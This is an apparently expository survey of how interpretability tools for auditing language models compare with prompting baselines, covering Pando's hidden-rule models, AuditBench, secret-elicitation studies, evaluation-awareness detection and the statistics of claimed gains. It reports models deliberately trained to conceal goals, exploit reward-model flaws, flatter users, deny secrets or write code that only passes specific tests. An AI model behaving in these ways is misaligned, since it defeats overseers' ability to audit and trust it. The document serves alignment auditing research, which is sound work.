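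Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to check whether Claude is aware of being tested. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA descriptions indicated this awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

These differences could also come from the text. Benchmark problems have a recognizable style, and the verbalizer is a copy of a model that may know the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. However, the rate changed as expected when they steered the target's activations toward or away from evaluation awareness. This is better evidence that the verbalizer reads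 the activations, although it doesn't show that awareness of a test changed what the model did.

Another defense of these tools is that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses and check those in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases from the NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving its cause and asked for five hypotheses. For each model and case, the published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least six of ten attempts.

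The test may overstate how well the guessers did, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and an earlier paper had already reported the rhyme planning in another Claude model. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right. But when CHIVE tested whether the tools help to tell a right hypothesis from a plausible wrong one, they didn't.

The researchers' post acknowledges that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, don't compare the interpretability tools with reading the transcript. For evaluation awareness, one could make this comparison by having a language model rate how much each transcript looks like a test. If the NLA still divided transcripts with equal ratings into two groups, and the model behaved differently in each, the activations would be providing information that the text didn't show.

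## Prompting alone in tests of models with planted behavior

The behaviors in CHIVE arose during ordinary training, so nobody knows their full causes. Researchers can instead test interpretability tools on a model they have trained to follow a hidden rule, keep a secret or pursue a concealed goal. Because they chose the behavior, they know the right explanation and can check whether an investigator finds it. They can also control how much the investigator could learn by simply asking the model.

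### The elicitation confound

Suppose a model recommends a car only if it has all-wheel drive. An investigator has a few of the model's answers and a tool that scores how much each detail of the car affected them. The drivetrain scores highest, and the investigator then predicts new answers better than a colleague without the tool. But if the colleague had started the model's answer with "yes, because" and let the model continue, the model might have written "it has all-wheel drive". This technique, called prefilling, requires no access to activations.

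An interpretability tool can seem to reveal something about a model's internals when prompting alone would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To separate the tools' contribution from that of prompting, they trained models whose explanations of their own decisions were accurate, missing or false, and tested the same tools on all three kinds.

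### Pando's hidden rules

Each Pando model makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a movie, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input gives values for ten fields, five with two possible values (such as black or white) and five with numbers (such as price). The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A rule of depth two might check the drivetrain first, then apply one price limit to cars with all-wheel drive and another to the rest.

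Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples per rule and kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. There were three training setups:

- **No explanation:** the training answers contain only the decision.
- **Faithful:** each answer also gives the real reasons, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
- **Unfaithful:** the decision is correct, but the reasons come from a different rule that shares no fields with the real one.

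With 20 models for each combination of decision, depth and setup, there were 720 in all.

To test a tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. The prompts and both language models stayed the same for every tool, so differences in accuracy come from the tool's output. One baseline used only the ten examples. Another added what the fine-tuned model wrote after a prefilled "yes, because" or "no, because".

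The table shows accuracy on the other 90 inputs, averaged over depths and decisions.

| Information given in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
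| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, with a vote among decision trees instead of GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

In the faithful setup, prefilling beat every tool. RelP, the modified gradient method from the circuit experiments, scored 6.4 points above the examples alone. That gain would have looked like a clear success without the comparison to prefilling.

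When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly three to five points. Across all three setups, accuracy with the other tools ranged from 2.3 points below to 0.5 points above accuracy with the examples alone. When given false explanations, GPT-5.1 named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance (21.8% against 15.2%) and was less accurate than with the examples alone.

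The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way. They mostly reflect differences between easy and hard rules, which affect all the methods alike, so comparisons between methods should be more precise than that.

RelP was better at finding the fields than the exact rule. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to score the fields that GPT-5.1 named. F1 combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named. Without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. At depth four, it led by 22.7 points in F1 but only 3.6 points in accuracy. A rule of that depth has 15 decision points, and knowing which fields matter doesn't reveal the price limit at each one.

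RelP's advantage also depends on how much the investigator can query the model. With three examples instead of ten, RelP led by about ten points in the setups with missing or false explanations, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. The examples were also random, whereas an investigator who chose the inputs could change one field at a time and see which changes flipped the decision. Pando has no such baseline, so its results may overstate how useful RelP would be to someone who can query the model freely.

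The gain also varied with the training data. The main results come from models trained on about 1,000 differently worded templates. Zhong and colleagues found that RelP added 6.3 points over the examples alone on car-buying models trained this way without explanations, and 2.2 points on models trained with a single fixed prose format.

### How much a tool can add in principle

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the examples, V the explanation obtained by prompting, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

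0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule, the rule and the input determine the decision, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on the best predictor.

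The proof starts from the best guess about a yes-or-no decision, which is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| if the probability of "yes" is p. The tool's output changes p to p′, so it can raise accuracy by at most the average of |p′ − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |p′ − p| is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two predictions. The average KL divergence is the mutual information.

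The bound is loose for small amounts of information. A five-point improvement requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, while a completely unpredictable yes-or-no decision contains 0.69 nats. The bound is therefore most useful for identifying cases where a tool cannot help at all.

It also applies only to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. The vote among decision trees used the same ten examples and no activations, yet it was 2.1 points more accurate than GPT-5.1 in the setup without explanations. The vote had the advantage of assuming, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree. Still, the examples contained information that GPT-5.1 didn't use. A tool could raise GPT-5.1's accuracy by directing it to that information, even if the tool's output added nothing new.

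### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

To find out what the tools measured, Zhong and colleagues took 80 of the car-buying models and had each tool score the five two-valued fields. For gradient methods, a field's score was the total over its tokens. For the logit lens, it was the average score of the token for the field's name, and for SAEs, the total activation of features whose descriptions mentioned the field. They then calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from the field's identity, its value, and whether the hidden rule used it.

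| Tool | Which field | Field's value | Used by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, favoring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A model given "a black BMW with AWD" represents the color, the brand and the drivetrain whether or not its rule uses them. The logit lens scores and most SAE scores reflected this, as they were consistently higher for some fields than for others regardless of the rule. Gradients are computed from the decision, which is what the investigator has to predict.

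The last row is harder to explain, because those SAE features were ranked by gradient. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't divide up the gradient well. The feature descriptions may also lower the score, since a feature counts only if its description mentions the field.

This analysis did not include circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature. Circuit tracing should have some of the gradient's advantages. But its output was so long that the researchers cut it to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's context window, so GPT-5.1 may have missed the relevant parts.

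### Seventy-eight attempts to do better

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code try to build a better investigator. It ran for about 25.5 hours, tested 78 versions and spent about $600. Its human supervisors gave encouragement but no advice on methods. It started with prefilling combined with plain gradients, then added RelP, candidate rules generated by a program, prompts for checking rules, and a more compact format. It tried and discarded more than 45 other ideas, including SAE features, attention weights and hidden states.

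| Test models | RelP | Best version found |
|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used in the search | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other decisions | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Unfaithful setup | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The gain on the car-buying models is probably a little inflated, because the search picked its best version by its results on those models. On the other tests, the gain was 1.4 points or less. The program that generates candidate rules needs no activations, so the examples-only baseline could use it too, which might remove some of the remaining gain.

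### Hidden objectives and secrets

In an auditing game, the investigator has to say what the planted behavior is, rather than predict decisions as in Pando. In an influential 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal this goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three of them found it.

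Results from four teams can't show how much any one tool helps, but Marks and colleagues also measured two black-box methods. Information about the model's flaws appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person text about an assistant's strange behavior. Sampling is easy to repeat, and at 11.4% per sample, 20 independent samples have a 91% chance of containing at least one such clue, although the investigator would still have to recognize it.

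In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, and both methods failed on it almost completely. One SAE feature was more promising because it activated both where the model exploited a flaw, for example by writing unnecessary decimals or recommending a movie, and on the training documents that described the flaws.

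This doesn't yet show uplift, because the researchers knew the goal and looked for features on prompts from the model's own training data. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and no blind investigator tried to use it. The unnecessary decimals and movie recommendations are visible in the model's answers, so a language model reading many answers would be a natural baseline. It might notice these odd habits, although connecting them to reward models would be harder.

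*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) planted secrets in models instead of goals. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and one answered as if the user were male or female. All of them denied knowing the secret. A smaller language model had to guess the secret from a single exchange, sometimes with the output of a tool. In the baseline, it saw only the prompt and the response.

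On ordinary prompts, tokens from the logit lens and SAE features raised the success rate above this baseline in most cases. As a null control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original model, which had no secret. This did not raise the success rate, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

On prompts that asked for the secret directly, prefilling and having the model write the user's turn both scored above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Random guessing would score 50% on gender. The tools that read activations also improved on the baseline in these two cases, but by less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Prefilling worked notably better when asking for it in another language.

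Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. A fair test of a tool therefore needs a prompt that requires the model to use what it knows. The black-box methods were also at a disadvantage because the guesser saw only one exchange. The researchers acknowledge that a person or a capable language model could often find the secret in a longer conversation.

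### AuditBench

AuditBench strengthens the black-box baseline by letting the investigator hold such conversations. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that only passes the specific tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in some models with example conversations and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models to conceal the behavior, some by imitating answers that didn't reveal it and others with a method called KTO, which also penalized answers that did.

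The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each tool.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
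| Scaffolded writing of the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts per call, and the investigator gets all the results. Scaffolding raised success by 16 to 23 points over ordinary chat, without access to activations. Without scaffolding, the investigator often didn't use the tools it had, and it made no text-completion calls in two-thirds of the runs that offered the tool.

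The five tools that use activations helped mainly on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, where they raised average success from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9%. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. The activation tools made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the weaker method, and they lowered success by about four points on models trained with KTO.

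How useful an interpretability tool looks depends on the baseline, as the results for planted opposition to AI regulation show. On one model, the investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight runs with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. Both were large improvements over ordinary chat, but scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs.

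The comparison favors the scaffolded tools in two ways. First, the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always reported on the same 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools could produce new prompts to test a hypothesis. A fairer comparison would include a scaffolded tool that also returned the activations for its new prompts. Second, the investigator, Haiku, was a small model. In one case, the SAE features related to the input format of programming contests, which was relevant because the model being investigated cheated on tests, but Haiku responded with generic coding questions. A stronger investigator might have made better use of the same features.

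### Describing how two models differ

An investigator who also has an earlier version of the model can ask how the two differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated methods for finding the differences. Both need only the models' responses to prompts, in this case 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users.

In the simpler method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group in a sentence such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the other method, a Llama model with an SAE reads all the answers. A program finds the features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini turns them into sentences. The SAE is therefore used to analyze the text of the answers and is never applied to the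 activations of the models under comparison.

Kempf and colleagues scored the sentences on five criteria. Two of them use 500 new prompts and a language model judge that decides which answer fits a sentence h better, if either does:

frequency(h) = (pairs where the judge picks one answer) / (all pairs)

accuracy(h) = (pairs where the judge picks the model that h names) / (pairs where the judge picks one answer)

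Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, in effect frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A sentence that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a sentence that describes a rare but reliable difference from one that is only slightly better than guessing.

The other criteria were how interesting and how abstract a sentence is, and how many of a method's sentences the judge accepts on the original prompts. Three language models rated interest and abstraction from 1 to 5.

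The two methods' sentences were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest in all three comparisons. The simpler method's sentences were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. A more abstract description isn't always better, since a precise one can be easier to check.

- **Risky financial advice:** both methods noticed that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. The simpler method's sentence about this was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of pairs. Only the simpler method noticed that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.
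- **Assumed gender:** neither method discovered that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed the user was female. The assumption rarely affected its answers to these prompts.
- **Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:** both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The simpler method described them as a way to organize information, while the SAE method mentioned pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation.

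Some of these findings need neither method. The researchers confirmed the differences by counting tokens, tables and equations, which a short program can do. Such counts would be a simple baseline for differences in style, although somebody has to decide in advance what to count.

The criteria also cover only the differences that a method reports, so they can't show what it missed. The gender case is an exception because the researchers had planted the answer. Access to the model's activations might also have helped most in that case.

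### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

All the planted behaviors share a weakness because researchers usually create them by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, which can make the behavior unusually visible in the activations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that simple interpretability techniques can reveal what some models were fine-tuned on. A tool that succeeds on such models may be detecting the topic of the training data, which a behavior that developed over months of varied training might not reveal in the same way.

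For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret, and the tools that read them were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. After the researchers added ten unrelated examples for every one about the secret, the tools were largely ineffective on direct questions about the secret word.

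Zhong and colleagues also mixed in unrelated text and found no benefit. But they used only one unrelated example for every four about the task, so their experiment is a much weaker test of the problem.

The results from naturally occurring behavior support the objection. Karvonen and colleagues chose the tools for CHIVE because those tools had worked in auditing games, but none of them provided uplift in CHIVE. However, the tasks also differ. In CHIVE, the investigator already sees the behavior and predicts what an edit will do, while in an auditing game it has to discover the behavior.

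Narrow fine-tuning can also exaggerate how well prompting works. In releasing AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents revealed their behavior in about 51% of answers to test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations. Text completion worked best on the document-trained models, probably because they had been trained to continue documents. A behavior with no documents describing it would be harder to find this way.

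Pando and AuditBench used existing SAEs that had not been trained on the fine-tuned models, so the SAEs may have lacked features for the planted behavior. The SAE in the game by Marks and colleagues had been trained on the invented documents, an advantage that an investigator of an unfamiliar model might not have.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both kinds of model the same task. They could run CHIVE's prompt edits on the AuditBench models and ask the same investigator, with the same tools, to predict the results. If the tools helped on the AuditBench models but not on natural behavior, narrow fine-tuning would be the likely reason. If they helped on neither, the difference would more likely come from the task.

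## How the choice of baseline changes the claimed gain

A pipeline's gain over its baseline can be large because the pipeline did well or because the baseline did badly. In AuditBench, activation oracles looked very useful compared with ordinary chat but unnecessary compared with scaffolded prompting.

### Three ways to state a gain

Let b be the baseline's score, s the pipeline's score and c the ceiling, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers state gains in three ways:

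absolute gain = s − b

share of remaining error removed = (s − b) / (1 − b)

gain scaled to the ceiling = (s − b) / (c − b)

Suppose a word list correctly predicts whether a feature is active on 90% of texts, a pipeline's description does so on 94%, and an expert's description on 95%. The pipeline gained four points over the word list, removed 40% of its errors and closed 80% of the gap to the expert. These figures all come from the same scores, but a four-point gain sounds modest while closing 80% of the gap sounds nearly perfect.

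Absolute gains are hard to compare between tasks of unequal difficulty, because an ability that starts lower tends to gain more points for the same effort. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) therefore measures gains as a share of the remaining error. The choice between these two measures can reverse a conclusion. In Pando, GPT-5.1 had to work out a model's hidden rule from ten of its decisions, with or without an interpretability tool. The table uses the accuracies that Zhong and colleagues reported for models trained without explanations.

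| Fields in the rule | Examples only | With RelP | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 6.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 6.4 | 18% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 3.6 | 8% |

RelP gained more points on four-field rules than on one-field rules, but it removed almost five times as large a share of the errors on one-field rules.

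A scaled gain is only as reliable as the ceiling used to compute it, and it is unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If the pipeline in the word-list example had scored 93% instead of 94%, its scaled gain would have fallen from 80% to 60%.

SAEBench includes a scaled gain called spurious correlation removal (SCR). Researchers train a probe to recognize a profession from texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe may rely on gender. They then remove the SAE features most associated with gender. The score is the resulting gain in the probe's accuracy, divided by the gap between its original accuracy and that of a probe trained on unbiased data. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested SCR on artificial activations with known features. A perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, so a high SCR score doesn't show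 that an SAE is close to ideal.

### One result, five gains

GPT-5.1 with RelP scored an average of 79.7% over the four depths in Pando's setup without explanations. The gain depends on which baseline score one subtracts from that average.

| Baseline | Accuracy | RelP's gain in points | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 65.1% | 14.6 | GPT-5.1 with RelP, against copying the decision on the most similar example |
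| Examples only | 75.0% | 4.7 | Adding RelP's output to what GPT-5.1 sees |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 3.3 | RelP's output, against the model's own account of its decision |
| Tree voting | 77.1% | 2.6 | GPT-5.1 with RelP, against a program that tries out decision trees |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 1.8 | RelP's changes to the gradient |

Someone advertising RelP could truthfully report the 14.6-point gain, although only 1.8 of those points come from RelP's improvements to the gradient. Having GPT-5.1 read the ten examples contributes 9.9 points, and adding plain gradients contributes another 2.9.

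The strongest baseline varies with depth. Of the four methods that don't use activations, nearest neighbor is the weakest for one-field rules, where RelP beats it by 23.8 points, but the strongest for four-field rules, where RelP's lead is 1.8 points. Tree voting scored 97.3% for one-field rules, slightly above RelP. Against the best of these four methods at each depth, RelP's average gain is about 2.3 points. This comparison is slightly biased against RelP, because choosing the best baseline after seeing the results favors methods that scored well by chance.

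A pipeline's gain can change while its own accuracy stays nearly the same, because the baseline's accuracy changes. Zhong and colleagues retrained some of the car-buying models with unrelated text mixed in. On rules of up to three fields, RelP's accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 87.6%, but its gain over the baseline of examples alone was 7.3 points without the extra text, 3.3 with added instruction-following data and 8.6 with added web pages.

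### Other metrics and other settings

RelP improves on the examples alone by 4.7 points of accuracy and by 16.8 points of F1 for naming the fields that the rule uses. The F1 gain is a fair measure, but only of naming the fields, and it falls to 4.8 points when the baseline is plain gradients.

F1 scores should also be compared with a trivial baseline, such as naming every field. If four of ten fields matter, an investigator who names all ten has 100% recall and 40% precision, for an F1 of 57%. That matches RelP's 56.7% on four-field rules and beats the examples-only score of 34.0% by 23 points. RelP's answers were much more precise, since 81% of the fields GPT-5.1 named when using it were correct. On shorter rules, naming every field scores far below RelP, so this strategy doesn't explain the average gain.

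When models had learned to explain themselves faithfully, RelP's 3.3-point gain over prefilling turned into a 2.4-point loss. When their explanations were false, RelP led prefilling by 5.6 points but led tree voting by only 0.2.

Tree voting does not use explanations, yet its accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 78.5% across the three setups. Each setup has its own randomly generated rules, so a difference of about two points between setups can come from random differences in the rules.

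Prompt wording can matter even more. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B that reported a gain of 37.2 F1 points with one prompt template and 3.0 with another. The baseline may have done badly with the first template, but they caution that the results don't establish this.

### What has to match

A fair comparison gives both methods the same labels, examples and access to the model, except where it is meant to test a difference in access. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that adjusts SAE features toward the known correct answer to repair answers corrupted by misleading documents. Comparing its success rate with that of a method that had to find the errors unaided would exaggerate the gain. Giving the baseline extra information makes the gain look smaller. Pando's tree voting assumed the right kind of rule and, according to Zhong and colleagues,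 took its candidate cutoffs from the values in the test inputs. RelP's 2.6-point gain over tree voting may therefore be an underestimate.

The number of attempts matters because the best of several scores is partly luck. If five versions of a tool are equally good and each score has an independent error of about one point, the best score will average 1.2 points too high. Zhong and colleagues evaluated 18 variants, including five based on SAEs in their full results, and reported the best of each family in their main table. This favored the SAE tools, which still didn't beat the examples alone, and so strengthens the negative result. To avoid this bias in a positive result, researchers can choose the variant on one set of models and score it on another. A strict compute limit can instead hide a real advantage, as it may have done for exact patching in MIB.

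Tuning can produce gains about as large as those of a new method. In the automated search for a better Pando investigator, switching from plain gradients to RelP added 0.8 points, and a two-line change to the prompt later added 0.6. If only the pipeline with access to activations had received the better prompt, the activations would seem to be responsible for that gain. Similarly, much of the SAE probes' advantage disappeared once the baseline could also pool information from several tokens. But giving every method the same prompt can hide a gain if the prompt doesn't explain how to use a tool's output.

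The pipeline and its baseline should also use the same language model to turn the evidence into an answer. A pipeline with a newer model than its baseline gets credit for that model's reasoning, while a weak model may fail to use good evidence, as Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did in AuditBench. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracies depend on both the quality of the tool and GPT-5.1's skill at using it, so they also measured how well each tool's raw scores separated the fields used by the rule from the others. RelP had an average AUC of 0.90, plain gradients 0.85 and the SAE methods about 0.50, which is chance level. GPT-5.1's skill is therefore unlikely to explain the SAE tools' failure.

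Researchers need to take the same care with judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, about as much as RelP's gain over the examples alone. The size of the effect changed with another judge and another set of answers, and on hard questions its direction changed too. So researchers can't correct for a different judging prompt by subtracting a fixed amount.

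### A paired comparison by hand

Suppose a baseline and a pipeline each predict the decisions of the same eight models.

| Model | Baseline | Pipeline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 98 | 6 |
| 3 | 85 | 93 | 8 |
| 4 | 80 | 92 | 12 |
| 5 | 68 | 66 | −2 |
| 6 | 64 | 74 | 10 |
| 7 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| Average | 75 | 80 | 5 |

An unpaired comparison treats the two columns as separate samples. The standard errors of the averages are 5.3 for the baseline and 5.7 for the pipeline, mostly because some models are much easier to predict than others. The standard error of the difference is √(5.3² + 5.7²) = 7.8, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to 22 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

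A paired comparison uses only the differences in the last column. They deviate from their average of 5 by −5, 1, 3, 7, −7, 5, −1 and −3. The squared deviations add up to 168, so the variance is 168 / 7 = 24 and the standard error is √(24 / 8) = 1.7. With eight models, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.36 standard errors, or 0.9 to 9.1 points. The gain is now distinguishable from zero, although its size is still very uncertain.

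Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for readers who have only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B).

In the example r is 0.95, which is why pairing helps so much.

Zhong and colleagues ran every method on the same models and examples but reported a separate interval for each method and no paired test. Those intervals correspond to standard errors of about 1.3 points each. RelP's 4.7-point gain over the examples alone has an unpaired 95% interval of about 1.0 to 8.4, so the gain is convincing even without pairing. Its 1.8-point gain over plain gradients has an unpaired interval of −1.8 to 5.4, which includes zero.

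That gain would be significant in a paired test if the two methods' scores had a correlation above about 0.75. The published averages for each depth imply a correlation of at least roughly 0.5 if the methods tend to agree on which rules of the same depth are harder. The true correlation could well be above 0.75, but checking this requires the scores for individual models.

### Repeated runs, related questions and judges

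An investigator that uses a language model may reach a different answer each time it runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from testing on a particular sample of questions. Averaging repeated runs reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more questions.

HumanEval is a coding test with 164 problems. For models that solve about half of them, Wang shows that the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Many gains in interpretability benchmarks are in that range.

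However, repeated runs don't count as new questions. AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 runs per tool. If these were all independent, the standard error of the 35.5% success rate with ordinary chat would be 1.6 points. But the models share 14 planted behaviors. If success depended entirely on the behavior, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 13 points. The true standard error is between these two values, and Miller's clustered standard errors estimate it. On one reading test with several questions per passage, clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones.

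Testing many tools also raises the chance of a false success. With 18 useless tools and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 60%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a test for whether any of several methods differ on the same questions. With only two methods, this test is equivalent to the paired test.

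None of these calculations accounts for the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they ignored variation between judge models and prompt wordings. More data made the problem worse, since the interval narrowed around a score that still depended on one judge and one prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores for feature descriptions also vary with the choice of texts.

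### Rerunning SAE benchmarks

If researchers evaluate the same SAE twice, any difference between the scores is noise. Chanin measured this noise by running six SAEBench evaluations five times each on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. For each evaluation, he used the standard deviation of the five scores to calculate the smallest difference that would be reliable at the 95% level between two SAEs scored once each. That difference is 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiplier is the product of √2, which accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78, the 95% threshold when the noise is estimated from only five runs.

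| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic descriptions of 1,000 features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, removing 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, removing 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

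Averaging over three runs per SAE should lower the threshold to about 2.3 standard deviations. The paper gives 1.6, which doesn't follow from its own formula.

Description scores are noisier with fewer features. With 200 features instead of 1,000, their standard deviation on another Gemma SAE was about 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 features. If their scores were about as noisy, the 0.02 gap between their fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs would be only 1.4 standard errors, too small to show that full training improved the descriptions.

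In the same 200-feature test, the trained SAE scored 0.790, and an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity scored 0.694. Training therefore added about 0.10, which is well above what noise would explain but much less impressive than the raw score of 0.790.

The thresholds cover only the noise from rerunning an evaluation, and retraining an SAE adds more. Chanin trained four similar variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each and computed 34 scores for them. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only seven scores, four of which were basic measures such as reconstruction error. Scores for automatic descriptions were not among the seven.

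For nine of the 34 scores, the three training seeds each produced a different best variant. That is fewer than the 13 or so (38%) expected if the best variant were random for each seed.

### Resampling the prompts behind a circuit

The circuit researchers find depends on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

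Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce these errors to about 5% and 10% of an edge's average effect. But a circuit includes only the edges above some cutoff, so small errors can change which edges it contains.

The researchers tested this with a bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, repeating some and leaving out others. They made 100 such datasets for each task, found a circuit from each and compared the circuits in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. This ratio averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means that they share 72% of their edges.

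Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

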